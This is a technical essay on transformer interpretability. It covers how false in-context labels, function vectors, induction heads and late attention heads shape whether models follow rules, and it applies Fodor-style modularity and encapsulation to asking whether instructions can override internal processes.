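A model that follows examples with reversed labels may still judge the review correctly internally. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested this in *Overthinking the Truth* on 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-J and Llama 2. They gave each model up to 40 examples, with either true labels or consistently wrong ones, and used the logit lens to read its prediction at every layer.

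In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for nearly all the tasks. After that, accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones. The researchers call this decline overthinking, because the model would have answered better if it had stopped earlier.

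To find which components cause the fall, they switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16 of 28. The table gives average accuracy over 14 tasks, corrected for the model's general preference for some labels.

| GPT-J | False examples | True examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |

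Removing the late attention heads helps as much as removing the late layers entirely, so attention causes nearly all of the accuracy loss in those layers. However, removing the heads doesn't fully restore the accuracy that the model reaches with true examples. The gap between true and false examples shrinks from 28.1 points to 16.3, so more than half of it was already present at layer 16. For many items, then, the model had not already reached the correct label before the late layers.

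The effect was also smaller in the two other models for which Halawi and colleagues give these figures. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy with false examples by less than a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. But stopping at a well-chosen earlier layer helped in all 11 models, including the instruction-tuned ones.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the fall to attention heads they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A false induction head attends to earlier examples of the same class and copies their label. If a prompt labels vegetables as "sport" and the model reaches "beet", such a head attends to the "sport" labels after the earlier vegetables and makes the model more likely to repeat that label. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of all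 heads, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false examples by 38.9% on average and hardly affected accuracy with true examples.

These heads can make a model follow reversed labels without representing a reversal rule. They only have to match an input to a similar earlier one and copy its label, so they still depend on the model's own classification of the inputs, which the reversed labels seem to contradict. An instruction such as "swap the two labels" provides no example label to copy. A model that follows it must convert its classification into the swapped label in some other way, so the results for false examples may not apply.

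### Function vectors

One candidate for how a model represents a rule is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that do most to make a model perform a task:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompts where the model performs task $t$ correctly, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads with the highest scores. As Davidson and colleagues describe the method, a head's score is the amount by which its average output raises the probability of the right answer $y$ on a prompt $\tilde{p}$ that doesn't specify the task:

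$$\text{effect}(\ell, j) = f\!\left(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}\right)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

If "Cairo" has a probability of 5% after a list of countries with scrambled capitals, and replacing the head's output with its average output raises that to 12%, the head scores 0.07.

The averages come from prompts about many different countries, so the vector can't contain a particular capital. When researchers add it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, a model given only "Egypt" tends to answer "Cairo". So the vector must encode something like "give the capital", which later layers apply to whatever country is in the prompt.

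Instructions and examples yield function vectors from mostly different heads. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads for examples had much larger individual effects than those for instructions, so a model's response to an instruction seems to depend on more heads, each with a smaller part. Heads chosen for their response to instructions still made fairly good vectors when the researchers recorded their outputs on examples, but heads chosen for their response to examples usually worked less well when recorded on instructions.

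The ability to form a useful vector from an instruction develops largely during post-training. In OLMo 2, whose developers released copies from several stages of training, the vectors improved after training on example answers and again after training on human preferences, but hardly at all after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Vectors from post-trained models also raised accuracy in three of the corresponding base models, nearly as much as in the post-trained versions. Those base models could evidently carry out the tasks once they had the vector, but they could not reliably produce it from an instruction.

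To see what happens when a rule opposes a habit, we need a task whose usual answer the rule forbids. The evidence so far doesn't show this, because naming a country's capital contradicts nothing the model has learned.

### Familiar phrases and familiar sums

Suppose a prompt reads "Complete the saying so that it ends in the word 'bus': The early bird catches the". To follow the instruction, the model must write "bus" where it would habitually write "worm". The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, included a task of this kind called Memo Trap. Larger models have memorised more phrases, and memorised them better, so they have a stronger habit to overcome.

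If the model answers "worm", we can't tell whether "bus" gained any support inside it. An answer of "bus" is also ambiguous, because an attention head could copy the word from the prompt without changing the process that completes the saying.

Arithmetic offers a cleaner version of this conflict, with evidence from inside the models. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were each one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". The habit of ordinary addition favours 6, but the examples call for 7. In their main behavioural test, which used numbers up to 999, the right answer never appeared among the earlier answers, so models couldn't get it by copying.

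Ye and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All six learned the rule to some extent, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. To find the components responsible, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on the altered sums and on ordinary ones. They then copied activations from the ordinary run into the altered run and checked whether the answer changed back from 7 to 6.

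Ye and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. The first group attends from each answer in the examples to the equals sign just before it. They suggest that the model has already worked out the ordinary sum at that equals sign, and that these heads register how the answer in the prompt differs from it. The second group attends from the final equals sign back to those answers and contributes the instruction to add one. The third group, in the last two layers, combines the results.

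With 16 examples, Gemma gave the altered sum 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with the same heads' outputs from the ordinary run, the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Doing this to six random heads made little difference. The model could therefore still add as usual, and following the rule depended on a few heads that modified the result.

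Each of these heads supplies only part of the rule. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs while the model processed prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the natural answer is 3. One head raised the score of the next number up, another lowered the score of the number itself, and a third favoured all larger digits. Together with the other heads, they made the model favour 4. The outputs thus behave like a function vector for a second step that follows the ordinary task. In Llama 2 7B, the heads are in layers 29 to 31 of 32, whereas the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found all come before layer 20.

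This is good evidence that a rule can leave a habitual process running and change its result afterwards. It is less certain that the models finish the ordinary sum before the heads act, because the draft at the equals sign is part of the proposed explanation and the replacement experiment doesn't test it directly. The models also learned the rule from examples, and an instruction to add one to every sum could use different heads, as instructions do for other tasks.

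Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in multiple-choice questions with shifted answer letters, in Caesar ciphers and in base-8 addition. Researchers have not established a similar mechanism for sayings. They could test a saying by replacing late heads' outputs in the "bus" prompt with the outputs those heads produce when the saying appears alone. If the model went back to "worm", that would show that the usual ending had remained available, and if it didn't, that would suggest that the instruction had changed something earlier.

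### Words with new meanings

The rules so far change which answer the model gives. A prompt can also redefine words, so that the model has to represent "apple" as something other than a fruit. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this by arranging 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid that the model isn't shown. Each prompt is a random walk on the grid, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", where each word neighbours the one before it. The only relevant meaning of "apple" is its place on the grid, which the model has to infer.

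They averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. After several hundred words, the first two components of the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B formed a recognisable map of the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The old meanings remained stronger in earlier layers. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on nearly opposite sides at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

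To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the prompt grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to predict the next word.

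When words already have an order, a prompt can add a new one without replacing the old. Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two principal components of the model's representations still showed the normal week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. Given enough context, the model still followed the new order, so a model can behave correctly even when it represents the new meaning more weakly than the old one.

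### When the task doesn't use the new representation

The grid might also form without helping the model. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that ordinary copying is enough for this task. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two words are neighbours, so "bird" is always a valid answer the next time "apple" appears. An induction circuit does this copying with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about each word to the vector of the next word, and an induction head uses this information to find which word followed the current one earlier.

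Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, while switching off 32 random heads reduced it only to about 0.85. The map of the grid remained clear without the induction heads, so a clear map is not enough for good predictions. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, accuracy fell to about 0.30 and the map broke down.

The explanation offered for the map is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors. A toy version starts with an unrelated random vector $e_i$ for each word and adds the average of its neighbours $N(i)$:

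$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

This single step is enough to produce a grid, even though nothing computes a map. If each word has four neighbours, and the original vectors have equal length and are at right angles, then two adjacent words have a cosine similarity of 0.4 after mixing, because each now contains a quarter of the other's original vector. Two diagonal words share two neighbours and have a similarity of 0.1, while words three or more steps apart still have a similarity of 0, so words closer together on the grid have closer vectors.

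This account doesn't explain why the map takes hundreds of words to become clear when previous-token heads are active from the first words of the prompt. Park and colleagues also report, as a preliminary result, that changing the vectors along the map's components affects the model's predictions, so the map may contribute to those predictions even if they come mostly from copying. Removing the previous-token heads can't settle this, because it damages both the map and the copying.

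A better test is a task that the model can't do by copying. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable for a prompt if it causally affects the model's response, and inert if it is present but does not. They taught grids and lines of words to three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, then gave them new tasks.

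One test only delays the prediction. All four models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although the map was at least as clear. Copying would explain the difference. When the walk is in the reply, the last token is a word from the walk, so an induction head can look up what followed that word before. When the walk is in the user's message, formatting tokens come between it and the answer, and looking up what followed those tokens earlier doesn't help.

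Another test requires the model to use the map itself. After the walk, the model saw up to ten pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy reached about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, this is not much better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk. That strategy never works for two-step rules, so 40% suggests the model made some use of the grid's structure.

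When Lepori and colleagues instead listed every word with its coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so the models' difficulty was not mainly in learning the rule. The map was also less clear at the words in the example pairs than at the same words in the walk. The mixing account would predict this, since the word before an item in a pair is usually not its neighbour on the grid.

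Even a clear map of the grid may form too late in the network for the model to use it. If the model places "apple" on the grid only around layer 26 of 32, few layers remain to find the word two places below it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making new meanings available to earlier layers might help, but they didn't test this.

The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, which can reason in writing before they answer. These models did better on lines of words, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The evidence for these models is only behavioural, because the researchers had no access to their activations. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt listed the coordinates, and they often recognised from a walk alone that the words formed a grid. Their difficulty was therefore in working out where each word belonged,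 or in using that information.

Stating these new meanings directly works better than implying them through a long series of examples. The statement might change the vectors of the redefined words, or it might serve as a list from which the model retrieves the meanings at later tokens. Researchers could find out which by comparing the words' vectors after a list of coordinates with those after a walk, and then swapping two words' positions in those vectors.

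## What counts as an encapsulated component when parameters are shared

When Gemma 2 9B followed a pattern that made every sum one too high, a few attention heads changed the result while the ordinary addition apparently continued. A process that continues despite one instruction may be a separate module, but this is weak evidence because a different instruction might stop it. The boundaries of such a module would also be hard to define, since all the model's tasks share the same weights.

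### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The idea of a mental module comes largely from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. His book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) lists nine typical features of modules, including speed, mandatory operation and characteristic patterns of breakdown. A system needs most of them to count as modular, and encapsulation is the most important, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of Fodor's examples is a parser, which works out the structure of a spoken sentence. It uses the sounds it receives and its own stored grammar, and it can't draw on anything else the listener knows.

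Encapsulation limits all the information a process can use, whereas cognitive impenetrability, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, limits only the influence of beliefs and goals. Speech perception may be cognitively impenetrable without being encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people who listen to a recording of "ba" while watching someone say "ga" report hearing "da", which suggests that speech perception draws on vision. A defender of encapsulation can reply that speech perception is one system with two kinds of input. Whether speech perception is encapsulated therefore depends on what we count as its input.

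Inaccessibility to report limits the information that flows out of a process. For example, listeners are aware of what a sentence means but not of the steps that produced that meaning. Line breaking in Claude may be inaccessible in this sense, since no character count appears in the J-space, but we can't infer from this which information the process can use.

Domain specificity concerns the range of problems a process handles. McGee and Blank (2024) note in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models* that people often confuse it with encapsulation. A system can work on only one kind of problem and still take in information from outside.

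A model's arithmetic could illustrate all four properties. It is domain-specific if it runs only on numbers, and inaccessible if the model can't report the digits it carries. It is impenetrable if an instruction to add wrongly leaves the internal sum unchanged. It is encapsulated only if it also produces the same sum whether the prompt describes the numbers as prices or as ages.

### Whether attention breaches encapsulation

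In a well-known picture, a Dalmatian is hard to make out among black dots until the viewer learns that it is there. This knowledge may help by directing attention to certain places and shapes. According to Quilty-Dunn's *Attention and Encapsulation*, Mole, Lupyan, Wu and Prinz are among those who think attention widely breaches encapsulation. Firestone and Scholl argue that at least some shifts of attention only change the input to perception, as moving one's eyes does. Quilty-Dunn defends the stronger claim that attention never breaches encapsulation, even when it acts in the middle of perceptual processing.

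The argument depends on the difference between using a piece of information and being affected by another process that uses it. Suppose people see things they want as closer than they are. If the system that estimates distance uses the desire itself as an input, it is not encapsulated from desires. But the desire might only make people attend more to the object, which strengthens the object's signal and changes the estimate. In that case, the distance system still draws on the same store of information as before.

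Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, separates impenetrability from encapsulation. If perception is a series of modules, a belief could alter what one module passes to the next. Perception as a whole would then be penetrable, but each module would still be encapsulated because it would use only its input and its own stored information. Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, hold that encapsulation entails impenetrability, so real cases of beliefs changing perception count against encapsulated modules. They think such cases exist, but grant that cases we can explain by a shift of attention don't count.

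This dispute matters for language models because an instruction can reach later tokens only through attention. However, attention in a transformer differs from the psychological kind, because it carries information as well as selecting it. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention it receives, and $W_V$ determines what the head carries forward. If position $j$ belongs to the instruction, the head adds some of the instruction's content to the stream at $i$, where later layers can use it. This is close to what Quilty-Dunn would count as access.

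An instruction can also change the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ among the sample tokens, so that a head takes more from a verb and less from a noun. Later layers then receive a different mixture of the same text, which is closer to directing a person's attention. To distinguish the two effects, researchers could run the model under the instruction with every head's attention shares fixed at their values from a neutral instruction of the same length. If the instruction's effect disappears, it depended on the changed shares, and if it remains, the content the heads carried was enough to produce it.

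### Why shared weights don't rule out encapsulation

Fodor's modules have their own databases, but a transformer has no obvious equivalent. Every layer reads from the same residual stream, so anything that attention brings to a position is available to all later components there. Every weight is also available to every task. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the weights, are a partial exception.)

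Taken literally, the definition of encapsulation is too easy for a transformer to satisfy. A head or a neuron computes a fixed function of its own weights and the vectors it receives, so if everything in those vectors counts as input, every component is encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy anticipates this problem and stipulates that information doesn't count as input just because a system draws on it while working. So we have to decide in advance what a process's input is. For a parser, it might be word order, word endings and parts of speech. The parser is then encapsulated if it is unaffected by other information in the vectors, such as what the words mean or what an instruction says.

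Sharing weights does not by itself give one computation access to information from another. A model processes a text and a later instruction with the same weights, but the causal mask prevents the instruction from affecting the text's vectors. Whether a component is encapsulated therefore depends on which information reaches its computation and changes the result.

A process also doesn't have to use everything in a shared stream. An MLP neuron responds to a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the stream's entries. If an instruction adds a vector $\delta$, the sum becomes

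$$w \cdot (h + \delta) = w \cdot h + w \cdot \delta$$

and the last term is zero if $\delta$ is at right angles to $w$. The instruction's content is then present at the neuron's position without directly changing that sum.

Exact right angles between directions are unlikely in a trained model, since it represents many more concepts than the stream has dimensions. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or ±0.016, so even an unrelated instruction would affect most neurons slightly. A large addition to the stream also shrinks everything else in it when the model rescales the stream. We should therefore expect encapsulation after an instruction to be a matter of degree.

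A process's own store need not be a separate set of weights either. Quilty-Dunn gives the example of the visual system, which infers shape from shading as if light came from above and slightly to the left. The system may represent this assumption, or the assumption may only be implicit in how the system transforms its input. If it is only implicit, another process cannot look it up, even if the two processes share some weights.

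### Candidate components

Researchers could look for encapsulation in at least six kinds of unit.

| Unit | What encapsulation would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Together they store all that one process draws on | A weight set used by only one process may still receive outside information |
| Attention head | Its attention and output depend only on the specified input | Other heads may do the same job |
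| Circuit | No outside information changes what any of its components contribute | Its boundary depends on the prompts used to find it |
| Direction | Its value depends only on specified earlier directions | Different methods can find different directions |
| Token position | Its vectors depend only on specified tokens | The limit applies to every process at that position |
| Function | The same specified input gives the same result under any prompt | It may run in different places in different prompts |

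Researchers usually judge whether weights are modular by whether those used for one ability can be removed without damaging others. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), a study of three open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, argues that this kind of modularity depends on how fine-grained the training data is. But even fully detachable weights could respond to an instruction, because being detachable only means that they are dedicated to one task.

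Attention heads look more promising because some of them specialise. In GPT-2 small, four heads consistently attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether the model depends on them. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" if the flower is the subject or "made" if the bed is. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. They then computed the model's preference for the true subject,

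$$\sigma = \frac{P - P_{\text{bed}}}{P_{\text{flower}} - P_{\text{bed}}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of "blooming" when the only alternative is "made", and $P_{\text{flower}}$ and $P_{\text{bed}}$ are the same probability after "The flower is" and "The bed is".

The preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, too often to conclude that the specialised heads have an unusually large effect. On another measure, which covers all possible next words, random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network may also carry information about the subject. If so, finding out whether these four heads are encapsulated would not settle whether the model's way of identifying subjects is encapsulated.

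A circuit can include such backups. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a circuit as the part of a network that is causally responsible for its behaviour on a task. But an instruction may lead the model to use pathways that it didn't use on the prompts from which researchers identified the circuit.

Directions in activation space can reveal divisions that single neurons don't show. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for separate syntactic and semantic subspaces in GPT-2 XL. On one of its measures, the two subspaces scored 0.33 and 0.16 when the method could only regroup whole neurons, and 0.85 and 0.67 when it could rotate the axes so that each new axis combined many neurons. This separation doesn't establish encapsulation, because a later layer can still read from both subspaces. The labels "syntactic" and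 "semantic" may also be imprecise. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) used grammatical nonsense sentences to show that probes for syntax rely partly on cues from meaning.

The function is the most useful unit for studying overrides, because an instruction override is a change in what a sub-process computes. Heads, circuits and directions are evidence of where the function runs for a particular prompt.

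### Syntax heads and implausible sentences

McGee and Blank directly tested individual attention heads for encapsulation. They looked for the heads in BERT and GPT-2 small that best tracked particular grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its direct object. BERT's best direct-object head linked the object to its verb 86% of the time, compared with 40% for always choosing the word at the most common distance. The subject heads were less specialised, scoring 61% against a baseline of 46% in BERT and 67% against 49% in GPT-2.

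For each relation, McGee and Blank wrote 50 pairs of sentences with the same structure, one plausible and one not, such as "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". If the direct-object head used only syntax, it should link "showed" to its direct object equally strongly in both. Each sentence also contained a lure. In the implausible version, the lure was a word that would make sense in the relation but doesn't belong there grammatically, such as "sculpture" in the second sentence.

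The researchers compared attention in the two versions, allowing for differences in word frequency.

| Relation | Correct link when implausible, BERT | Link with lure, BERT | Correct link when implausible, GPT-2 | Link with lure, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | Weaker | No clear change | Weaker | Stronger |
| Subject | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |
| Object of a preposition | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | No clear change |
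| Indirect object | No clear change | No clear change | Not tested | Not tested |

Implausibility weakened the correct link in six of seven tests. In the implausible sentences, the direct-object heads in both models gave the lure more attention than the correct word. Most of the sentences were grammatically unambiguous at the point of measurement, so grammar alone was enough to identify the correct link.

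This tests encapsulation because it keeps the grammatical structure fixed while changing information outside the head's supposed domain. The heads in six of the tests failed. This result does not depend on whether models can parse nonsense because, as McGee and Blank point out, a parser that can use meaning may still be able to parse without it.

Plausible combinations are also more common in training text, so the heads might be responding to familiar word pairs rather than to plausibility. McGee and Blank propose testing sentences that make sense but contain a rare word, such as "The guide showed the visitor a cyanotype". This would show whether the heads use plausibility or familiarity. Neither is syntactic information, so both explanations count against a purely syntactic head.

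Clarke's argument suggests another reservation, which is that earlier layers may have already combined grammar and meaning in the vectors the head reads. The head might then apply the same simple test to every pair of vectors, and its attention would change only because its input did. Researchers could check this by replacing the vectors in an implausible sentence with those from a plausible one, one layer at a time, to find where the attention recovers.

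The results also apply to heads and may not apply to the model's syntax as a whole. GPT-2's subject head in this study is one of the four that Timkey and Linzen redirected with limited effect. The model has other components that track plausibility. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that 18 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are particularly good at it. These heads respond to plausible noun-verb pairs even when the noun and verb have no grammatical relation.

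None of these experiments included instructions, so they don't show whether the heads are cognitively impenetrable. Researchers could test this by telling an instruction-trained model to ignore meaning and attend only to grammar, then giving it the same sentences. If the links in the implausible sentences became as strong as those in the plausible ones, the instruction would have changed how the heads use meaning.

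### Separate neurons for separate kinds of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, make a much broader claim about modularity. They tested six instruction-trained models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks cover language (eight tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code (20), physical reasoning (nine) and social reasoning (nine). Neuroscientists attribute these four domains to different networks in the human brain.

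Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron $i$, Han and colleagues estimated its contribution at the last token before the answer:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The difference in brackets is how much the neuron's activation $z_i$ changes between the two problems. The gradient $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on the neuron. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then compared these sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

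The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering without the domain labels largely recovered the four domains. Han and colleagues also tested the neurons' causal role. While the model did one task, they set the top neurons for a different task to the activations those neurons would have had on the alternative problem.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
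|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. GPT-2 small, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, separated only language from the other domains. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the divisions reflect how capable models solve the tasks, not just differences in vocabulary between domains.

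The separation is partial. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of 12.9% share about 23% of their members, and those with an index of 3.0% share about 6%. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons would have an index of only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as expected by chance. The separation is also weaker for larger sets. With the top 5% of neurons, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

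The size of the losses also depends on the intervention, since activations from the alternative problem push the model towards a specific wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average activations instead, which they tried in only one model, losses were about 2 to 8 points within domains and about 0.6 points across domains, so they were still larger within domains.

These experiments measure specialisation, which includes domain specificity and whether one ability can be damaged without the others. They identify which neurons affect an answer, but they do not test encapsulation, which depends on what information affects those neurons. A neuron that matters only for physical reasoning could still respond to the user's opinions or to an instruction to assume that wood sinks. Han and colleagues expect the reasoning systems to get their input from the language neurons.

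Some of the neurons probably respond to what the prompt asks. In at least six of the tasks, the two versions ask different questions about the same facts. One task asks which object is easier or harder to stack, and another asks the model to sort numbers in ascending or descending order. The analysis selects neurons that change between the versions, so for these tasks it may select neurons that represent the request.

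Researchers could use the same neurons to test encapsulation. They could keep a physics problem fixed, change an instruction about how to answer it, and compare the neurons' activations with those under a neutral instruction. If the neurons kept computing the same physical outcome while the answer changed, that instruction would not have overridden their computation.

### Five explanations of a failed override

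When a belief appears to affect what someone perceives, critics often have another explanation. Stokes and Bergeron list four: the belief may have changed the person's memory, attention or judgement, or the perceptual system may have adjusted by itself. We also need to consider alternative explanations when an instruction seems to have no effect on a process.

Suppose a prompt says that in a certain dialect, verbs agree with the nearest noun, and then gives "The keys to the cabinet". Under this rule, the next word should be "is", but the model still gives "are" a higher probability. A probe at "cabinet" shows that the model has selected "keys" as the noun that controls the verb, just as it does after a neutral instruction. Five explanations are possible.

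| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture blocks the information | Check whether the rule reaches the process's input; if it doesn't, insert it there | The model now selects "cabinet" |
| The process ignores information it receives | Strengthen the rule where it already reaches the process | The model still selects "keys", although other inputs can change the choice |
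| Training never rewarded using it | Train the model briefly on other dialect rules, then test this one | The original process now selects "cabinet" |
| The instruction was too weak or misunderstood | Reword it, add examples, and ask which noun the rule picks out | A clearer prompt makes the model select "cabinet" |
| The measurement missed the change | Copy the process's whole output from the instructed run into the neutral run | The score of "is" rises |

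It is best to check the probe first, because a faulty one would undermine the other tests. The probe should at least detect the difference between "The keys to the cabinet" and "The cabinet for the keys", in which the controlling noun changes. A probe that passes this test can still miss a change caused by the instruction if the model represents it in another direction. Copying the whole output avoids this problem, since the researchers don't need to know what form the change takes. They should also measure the direct effect on the score of "is", because later layers might cancel the change.

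The next step is to check the instruction. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so failure under one badly worded rule is weak evidence. If the model can identify "cabinet" as the noun the rule selects but still writes "are", it has interpreted the rule correctly. The instruction may still be too weak, as in Minder and colleagues' experiment, where steering switched Llama between answering from memory and answering from context more reliably than written instructions did.

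The order of layers can be an architectural limit, as the causal mask is. A model might not represent the meaning of the dialect rule until layer 20, too late to affect the noun it selects in layer 12. Copying the late representation of the rule into an earlier layer would test this, but the copy might fail because the two layers use different formats. It would be better to copy an earlier-layer representation from a prompt in which the model already follows the rule.

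If the rule is present at the process's input, the architecture has not blocked it, and strengthening the rule can show whether it affects the process. This test also needs a comparison in which something else changes the process. For example, if replacing the model's representation of "keys" with one of "key" changes the preferred verb to "is", the process responds to interventions of that kind, which makes a failure to respond to the rule more informative.

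This explanation and the previous one can both be true, because training explains why a process ignores information. They differ in what should happen after more training. If a little training on other rules makes the original process use this rule, the process could use the information but had not learned to. Researchers must also check that the model hasn't learned a new way around the process, by restoring the original components' old outputs and seeing whether the override disappears.

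The lack of a direct reward is not a sufficient explanation, because the open Olmo models gained control over their activations during pretraining, although no stage trained them to do so. Successful retraining also doesn't show that the process was never encapsulated. In Quilty-Dunn's account, encapsulation concerns what a process can use at a given time, and learning may change this. Similarly, susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with culture and age, which is evidence that experience shapes vision, not that a viewer's present beliefs can correct it.

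### A criterion for a stated range of instructions

No experiment can show that a process resists every possible instruction, so a claim of encapsulation should state which instructions it covers. It should also state how much change is acceptable, since small changes are almost unavoidable in a shared residual stream. One way to measure the change caused by instruction $i$ is

$$R(i) = \frac{D(i, n_1) - D(n_2, n_1)}{D_{\text{text}}}$$

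Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are neutral instructions of the same length as $i$. $D(i, n_1)$ is the average distance between the process's outputs on the same texts under $i$ and $n_1$, and $D(n_2, n_1)$ is the distance that changing the neutral wording produces. $D_{\text{text}}$ is the distance when the text itself changes in the property the process computes, such as which noun controls the verb. An $R$ of 0 means the instruction has no more effect than neutral wording, and an $R$ of 1 means it changes the process as much as that change in the text does.

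A process resists a range of instructions if the following conditions hold for each one tested:

- The instruction reaches the tokens where the process runs.
- The model understands it, as shown by its answers or by a change in some other process.
- The measurement can detect a real change in the text.
- The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $R$ is below a limit set in advance, such as 0.1.

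This establishes that the process is impenetrable to the chosen instructions. For the process to count as encapsulated from their content, $R$ must also stay below the limit when researchers strengthen that content at the process's input, up to levels that ordinary prompts produce. If the causal mask keeps the instruction from reaching the process, the process is encapsulated from it only in that prompt layout, and the researchers should say so.

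Existing results rarely meet this standard. Gurnee and colleagues tested instructions to imagine false properties of a text, such as that JavaScript was Python. Without the correction for neutral wording, the probe shifts imply that $R$ could be as high as 0.17 to 0.33. These results don't establish resistance at a limit of 0.1. They might establish it at a limit of 0.4, but only for this kind of instruction.

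The number of instructions tested also matters. If researchers draw $n$ instructions at random from the stated range and none changes the process by more than the limit, the 95% upper bound on the share of instructions in that range that would do so is about $3/n$. The bound is 5% with 60 instructions and close to half with only 5.
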